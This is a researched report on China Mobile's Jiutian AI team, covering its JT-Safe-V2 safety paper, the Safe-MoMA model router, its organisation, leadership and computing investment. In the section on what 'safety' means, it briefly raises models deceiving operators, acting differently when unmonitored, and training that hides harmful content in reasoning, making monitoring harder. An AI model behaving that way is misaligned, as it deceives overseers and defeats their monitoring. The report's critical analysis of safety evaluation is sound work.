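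The paper includes two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient to see what it contributes. In the first, the team continued training a well-trained model with and without the labels. From early on, the version trained with labels stayed ahead on three general-knowledge tests, MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU.

The second experiment compared fine-tuning with and without the labels. With them, JT-Safe-V2 gained 4.94 points on TruthfulQA and 2.53 on Chinese-SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but only about a third of a point on C-Eval and CMMLU. Three Qwen models gained less on the first two tests, and the largest got worse on three of the four tests. Feng and colleagues concluded that labels help when a model has learned to use them in earlier training. The results fit that explanation, but other differences between the models could also have produced them.

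These experiments support the claim that context improves factual answers, but none of them measures whether it makes a model less likely to produce harmful material. The team also didn't remove the three layers one at a time, so it has little basis for calling the three-layer scheme "necessary", and it reports no ablation of checkpoint averaging. Even with labels, JT-Safe-V2 scored only 50.5 on Chinese-SimpleQA, far behind Qwen3-235B at 82.6 and the smaller Qwen3-30B at 68.8, which is a serious weakness in a model that is supposed to be trustworthy.

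### Routing work to other companies' models

The paper also introduces Safe-MoMA, a system that routes requests to models or agents. The team first looks for tasks on which models differ widely, to learn what each is good at. It then trains a router by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task minus penalties for cost and delay. The router can choose one model, one agent with tools, or several agents working together.

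Feng and colleagues report that Safe-MoMA costs less than using the largest model alone, but they put the saving at more than 30% in the abstract and 42% in the introduction. The results support the abstract's figure. In its performance-first mode, the router averaged 70.1 on three tests, against 68.6 for Qwen3-235B, and cost 31.46% less. None of the reported comparisons gives 42%. The three tests cover competition mathematics, coding and factual questions, so they do not measure whether the system is safe.

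Safe-MoMA sends difficult reasoning to DeepSeek, creative writing to Qwen and programming to Kimi or GLM, all from other Chinese developers. The only China Mobile entries on its list of preferred models are MIGU's music and video services. JT-Safe-V2 is not on the list, even though the paper says the system builds on it. By 2026, China Mobile's researchers were apparently prepared to use competitors' models for most kinds of work, which makes commercial sense but fits poorly with the self-reliance claim of 2023.

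### What "safety" means here

In these papers, safety covers giving factually reliable answers, refusing harmful requests, and behaving acceptably as an agent inside a company. It also includes political control of content. The 2025 safety training addressed politically sensitive material alongside discrimination, abuse, pornography, prohibited content and misinformation, with extra rules for fields such as Communist Party work and government affairs.

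None of the listed tests covers deception or loss of control, in which a model deliberately misleads its operators or resists correction. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, which it can do without intent to deceive. AgentHarm measures whether an agent will carry out a malicious user's request, so the danger it tests for comes from the user. A model could do well on all 21 tests and still behave differently when its input suggested that no one was monitoring it.

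One part of the 2025 method addresses a model's hidden behaviour. Feng and colleagues noticed that a model could refuse to explain how to make napalm but discuss ingredients in the reasoning before its answer, so they trained it on examples in which both the reasoning and the answer were harmless. This keeps harmful information out of the reasoning, but it may also make the model harder to monitor, because researchers check a model's reasoning for signs of harmful behaviour.

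### Second in the world?

In July 2026, China Mobile's 35-billion-parameter model supposedly ranked second in the world among lightweight models. A China Daily report carried by The Star cited "international benchmark lists" for this but named none, and the ranking remains unidentified.

The ranking may come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Its *JT-35B-Flash* entry covers a China Mobile model of the right size, released on 14 May 2026, but shows no score or rank for it. The firm has a "small" class for open-weights models of 4 to 40 billion parameters, but JT-35B-Flash is closed, so the firm compares it with models of similar price. China Mobile may have filtered the firm's results by size itself, used a different list, or meant JT-Safe-V2, which is also a 35B model.

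Artificial Analysis' *JT-4.1 Flash 236B A21B*, which gives a November 2026 release date, puts this larger China Mobile model at 19 on the firm's general index, where the median for comparable models is 31. This is the only independent overall score available for a recent Jiutian model. It does not rule out a high rank for the 35B model in July, since the two models are in different comparison groups.

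## The Jiutian institute and company: founding, leadership and place in the group

The team behind China Mobile's large models began in the China Mobile Research Institute. Two newer bodies use the Jiutian name: the Jiutian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (九天人工智能研究院) and a company, China Mobile Jiutian Artificial Intelligence Technology Co Ltd. The company debuted publicly in July 2025. Details about the institute are much harder to establish.

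### The institute

The founding date of China Mobile's Jiutian institute is unknown. No founding document or dated use of its full Chinese name has been found. The main evidence of the institute is the signature "JIUTIAN Research" on the model team's recent papers.

The affiliations listed on papers give only a rough order of events. In October 2023, Zhao and colleagues still listed the China Mobile Research Institute on their paper about the Jiutian network simulator. If the model team also used that affiliation then, it adopted the new one later. But Zhao and colleagues may have worked in a different group, and a laboratory can change the name on its papers long after a reorganisation, or without one.

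MWC Barcelona's profile of Feng for its March 2026 conference also omits the institute and credits her with leading "the company's AI team". China Daily's July 2025 report on the new company omits it too. China Mobile may use the institute mainly as a name for publishing research, but that is a guess.

### The company

China Daily reported on 30 July 2025 that China Mobile had inaugurated the Jiutian company at an event in Shanghai. The company's registration date, capital, owner and legal representative are unknown. China's public company register should list all four, because every limited company has to file them. The inauguration date may not be the founding date, since a Chinese company legally exists from the day it receives its business licence, which can be months before a ceremony.

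The most important missing fact is who owns the Jiutian company. If the listed company owns it, public shareholders pay for the research and share in the results. If the state-owned parent owns it, the listed company's provincial businesses may be buying AI from a sister company. That would be the kind of conflict of interest China Mobile warned American investors about in its 2018 filing.

### One body or two?

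The institute and the company are probably two names for largely the same team, though no known document links them. When China Daily reported the company's inauguration, it described the "Jiutian team", its 12-year record and its 2023 model, which suggests that China Mobile gave an existing team a company rather than starting a new laboratory. Feng, who has led that team since 2013, is also the lead author of the JT-Safe papers. Chinese state bodies often run one staff under two names, which would make sense here because a company can sign contracts and an institute's name looks better on a research paper.

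China Mobile's Research Institute still does its own AI work, and neither the Jiutian institute nor the Jiutian company has replaced it. Deep News' *China Mobile Research Institute's Self-Developed Communication Expert Intelligent Agent Successfully Launched*, dated 5 September and apparently from 2025, describes an assistant that the Research Institute developed for engineers who run wireless networks. The assistant answers questions by combining a large model with pattern recognition and a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts and the links between them. The Research Institute launched it at China Mobile's Jiangsu company only weeks after the Jiutian company opened.

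In October 2026 the Research Institute won its first commercial contract for a base station that handles AI computing as well as phone traffic. The financial news site 东方财富网 (East Money) covered the deal in *中国移动研究院自研通智一体基站迈入商用阶段* (2026). The system, which the Research Institute built with another China Mobile institute in Jiangsu, will go into a robotics centre in Suzhou.

When the Jiutian team got its own company, the Research Institute kept at least the AI work closest to the network. It is unknown whether the company reports to the Research Institute or directly to headquarters.

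### Who leads the work

In June 2019, TelecomTV listed Feng as chief scientist and as general manager of the AI and Intelligent Operation R&D Center. ONE Summit's profile for its 2025 conference has the same titles, but the text is probably old, because it lists her as a senior member of the IEEE, the engineers' association. The 2026 profile from MWC Barcelona lists her as a fellow, a higher grade.

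The 2026 profile lists only one post for her at China Mobile, chief scientist of the group. She may have stopped heading the centre by then, or the organisers may have left that post out. An undated profile from MWC Barcelona lists Di Jin as deputy general manager of the "AI & Smart Operations Center", presumably the same centre, but does not name his superior.

The heads of the Jiutian institute and the Jiutian company are unknown. Feng is the obvious candidate for the institute. Who runs the company is less clear, because "chief scientist" is not necessarily a management post, and China Mobile could have put an executive in charge of the business.

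According to the 2026 profile, the Jiutian portfolio supports over 3,700 production applications. China Mobile had counted more than 100 AI "scenarios" in 2019, but the two figures are probably not comparable, since one scenario could contain many applications. Feng's team has also worked on 21 national-level research projects and has over 30 wins in international algorithm contests, according to the profile. It doesn't list the projects or their funders, though "national-level" normally implies a central government programme.

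The leadership above Feng changed. The technology news site DoNews reported on 22 December 2025 that Yang Jie had resigned as chairman of the listed company because of his age and that Chen Zhongyue had succeeded him the same day. Yang had presented both the 2023 model and the Huanxin community. Chen was already chairman of the state-owned parent.

Chen has given AI a larger place in the company's strategy. In a speech in Shanghai in June 2026, he put "intelligence first" and described China Mobile's future as that of a "technology services company", according to DoNews' summary, *中国移动董事长陈忠岳：移动智能 无界普惠* (2026). *China Mobile outlines 'mobile intelligence' vision at MWC Shanghai* (Tomás, 2026) reports the same plan to expand from mobile communication into computing and AI. China Mobile now counts "intelligent services" as one of its three main businesses, alongside communications and computing,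 according to *中国移动亮相2026MWC上海展 好网络筑牢数智底座* (2026) from 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua.

Zhang Dong, a deputy general manager, speaks for the group on AI. He presented its AI work at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 and, as Sina reported, gave a keynote on trustworthy AI at a big-data fair in August. These appearances suggest AI is part of his brief, but no known document shows that he is formally in charge of it.

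Headquarters also has a Digital Intelligence Department, which organises a contest named after Jiutian and Wutong, the group's big-data brand. Guangxi University's *The 5th China Mobile "Jiutian · Wutong" Cup Digital Intelligence Innovation Competition* describes the contest. The department seems to promote the use of AI across the group, while the Jiutian team supplies much of the technology.

### The Huanxin community

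China Mobile takes direction on AI from SASAC, its state owner. The clearest example is the Huanxin community, an open-source platform that China Mobile leads "guided by ministries", including SASAC. It opened at the same Shanghai event as the Jiutian company. Companies, universities and individual developers can use it to find computing power, data and models, and to train and run their own models.

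At the launch, China Mobile listed what Huanxin had to offer:

- over 2,000 Chinese-made AI accelerator cards, which the three big state telecom operators had contributed
- 274 open-source models and 10 proprietary ones
- 13 industry datasets, in fields including telecoms, petrochemicals, energy, defence, agriculture and finance, plus five types of general data
- 40 "strategic high-value" scenarios from 16 industries, as examples of where to apply AI

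The platform is meant more to develop the AI industry than to serve China Mobile. Yang said it would help Chinese AI chips and foundation models mature faster. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecom industry association, told China Daily that a shortage of usable industry data and an inefficient supply of computing power were holding back AI in China, and that the platform would especially help smaller firms.

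Huanxin addresses both problems, but its computing power is modest. Its two thousand cards, from three operators, are roughly a fifth of the number in one of China Mobile's larger clusters. That is enough to adapt existing models and test them on Chinese chips, but not to train many large models from scratch.

China Mobile also reported that over 90 enterprises, more than 50 universities and over 20 other organisations were taking part. These counts don't show how many participants had trained a model or put one to use.

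SASAC unveiled Huanxin 2.0 at a forum in July 2026, The Star reported. It has better infrastructure and more on applications, competitions and training. At the forum, two China Mobile projects were named to a list of "100 Strategic High-Value Scenarios", probably an expansion of the 40 from the year before. One is a digital twin (a working virtual copy) for managing water, and the other uses AI in car manufacturing. Neither involves running a telecom network, unlike the uses China Mobile presented in 2018.

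### Money and computing

On 11 October 2025 China Mobile pledged to double its overall investment in AI by the end of 2028. It also promised the largest AI computing infrastructure in China, with a capacity of more than 100 EFLOPS (100 quintillion calculations a second), and said it would explore building a cluster of 100,000 cards. The news site Taibo reported these targets in *China Mobile: Double investment in artificial intelligence by the end of 2028* (2025).

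It will be hard to tell whether China Mobile keeps the investment pledge. The announcement gives no starting figure, and "double" could refer to spending per year or to a running total. "AI investment" could also cover anything from researchers' salaries to data-centre buildings.

The computing target is more specific, and China Mobile seems to have reached it. In July 2026, more than two years before the deadline, Zhang reported over 107 EFLOPS. He listed several clusters with over 10,000 GPUs each, 12 regional centres and 1,500 smaller "edge" nodes closer to users. The company may have built very quickly, the target may have been easy, or the total may include partners' computing, since China Mobile has been connecting other owners' machines to its network. The 100,000-card cluster looks like the harder goal, and Zhang did not report one.

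If the figure of 107 EFLOPS refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for AI, it equals the peak speed of about 340,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The Jiutian team can use only part of this capacity, because China Mobile also sells computing to customers and needs it for its own services. The team's share is unknown.

China Mobile can afford to spend heavily. DoNews reported 2025 revenue of RMB 1.05 trillion and profit of RMB 137.1 billion. But revenue grew only 0.9% that year, profit fell 0.9%, and in the first quarter of 2026 profit was down 4.2% from a year earlier. These results help explain why an operator would want AI to become a main business, and may also limit how long the company will fund research that doesn't make money.

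The 2025 plan also included goals for the laboratory. According to China Daily, China Mobile wanted to raise the Jiutian model into the global top tier, supply 15 high-quality industry datasets and build a pool of AI specialists. The first goal was still far off in November 2026, judging by Artificial Analysis's independent score for JT-4.1 Flash, which is well below the median for comparable models.

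### AI from other parts of the group

Jiutian is not all of China Mobile's AI. The group's Network Department and its Zhejiang company are behind TieYing, a security agent.

China Mobile's Shanghai industry research institute has its own series of "spatiotemporal" models. These reconstruct a place from sensor data, interpret what is happening there and predict what will happen next. The institute built them from its work on 5G, AI and BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, and released them in October 2026 for four scales:

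- **Terrain:** picking out features in aerial and satellite data, and detecting changes over time.
- **City:** digital twins of industrial parks and their equipment.
- **Area:** following vehicles across several cameras to predict congestion and conflicts at junctions.
- **Local:** combining what a car senses inside and outside the cabin, so that it can offer help before the driver asks.

This comes from Yicai's *推动人工智能技术走出实验室，中国移动发布时空智能系列模型能力及标杆场景* (2026), a promotional article that has the keyword "advertising" and includes no test results. It credits the Shanghai institute with the models and doesn't mention Jiutian. The article is good evidence of who made the models, but weak evidence that they work well.

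The more than 50 industry models and 5,000 "AI+" projects that Zhang reported in July 2026 are therefore totals for the whole group, not just the Jiutian team. Subtracting Feng's 3,700 applications from the 5,000 projects wouldn't give the other units' share, because the two counts measure different things.

### What the team gains and loses

A laboratory inside China Mobile can work on the company's network. *UoMo* (2024) describes a model that forecasts mobile traffic and was deployed on the Jiutian platform, where its forecasts helped to choose network settings. The researchers judged the results by coverage, data speed and energy use. According to them, developers can use the platform to test products with real network data and then put them into operation. Few independent laboratories could offer that. The test in the paper was more limited, though, because it used predefined city layouts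 and movement data.

Access to customers is another advantage. The provincial companies need AI for their own networks and call centres, and SASAC can bring in other state-owned groups as customers. But these customers no longer have to use Jiutian models. In May 2026 China Mobile launched MoMA, a service that gives access to over 300 models, including Jiutian, DeepSeek and Qwen. 新华网 reported that routing, caching and compression cut MoMA's cost per token by about 30%. MoMA resembles Safe-MoMA, the router in the JT-Safe-V2 paper, in name and method, so some of the team's research may have gone into the product.

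The group opened MoMA further in November 2026. DoNews' *中国移动发布MoMA开放计划，共筑AI产业繁荣新生态* (2026) describes a plan that lets outside developers release models on MoMA the day they come out and tune them jointly with China Mobile. That month 东方财富网 also reported, in *中国移动与智谱（Z.ai）正式签署合作协议* (2026), that Zhipu's GLM models would join China Mobile's cloud. The group can now make money from AI whether or not customers choose Jiutian, which is sensible for China Mobile but means the Jiutian team has to compete with outside models for its own employer's customers.

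Capital is the most obvious benefit, but at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in June 2026, Feng warned that chips and models change so fast that hardware in a new data centre could be idle six months after it opens. TMTPost's *中国移动冯俊兰：AI基础设施面临“算力通胀”风险，企业转型切忌等待完美* (2026) reports that she wanted more openness and a wider variety of technology in response. She was speaking about the industry in general, but few companies have more at stake than China Mobile, which plans to build the largest AI infrastructure in China.

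She also said that the main obstacle to companies using AI was their own data, systems and costs, rather than the technology. She advised companies to start with small, specific problems and learn by doing. If she is right, access to large state-owned customers is less useful than it seems until those customers are ready to use AI.

State ownership also brings industrial priorities, most clearly the use of Chinese chips. 神州鲲泰 (Shenzhou Kuntai), a server maker, says it has supplied liquid-cooled machines with Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend processors for the daily training of a Jiutian language model. This is only partial evidence of what hardware the team uses, because it comes from an undated sales page that doesn't identify the model's version. Work on Chinese chips protects the team against export controls and helps improve the chips for everyone else, but it also takes up engineers' time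 that a laboratory with free access to Nvidia's hardware could spend on its models.

The evidence on speed is weaker. China Mobile's general model came out later than those of several Chinese rivals, and the company's latest independent score is low. Slow decisions in a large state-owned group could explain both, but so could a shortage of good chips or experienced researchers.

The Jiutian team's pay is not public. SASAC regulates the total wage bill of central state-owned enterprises, which could make it hard for them to match offers from private AI companies. It allows some flexibility for scientific staff, which might be easier to use in a separate company. That would be a practical reason to give the team its own company, but China Mobile has not said whether this influenced its decision.
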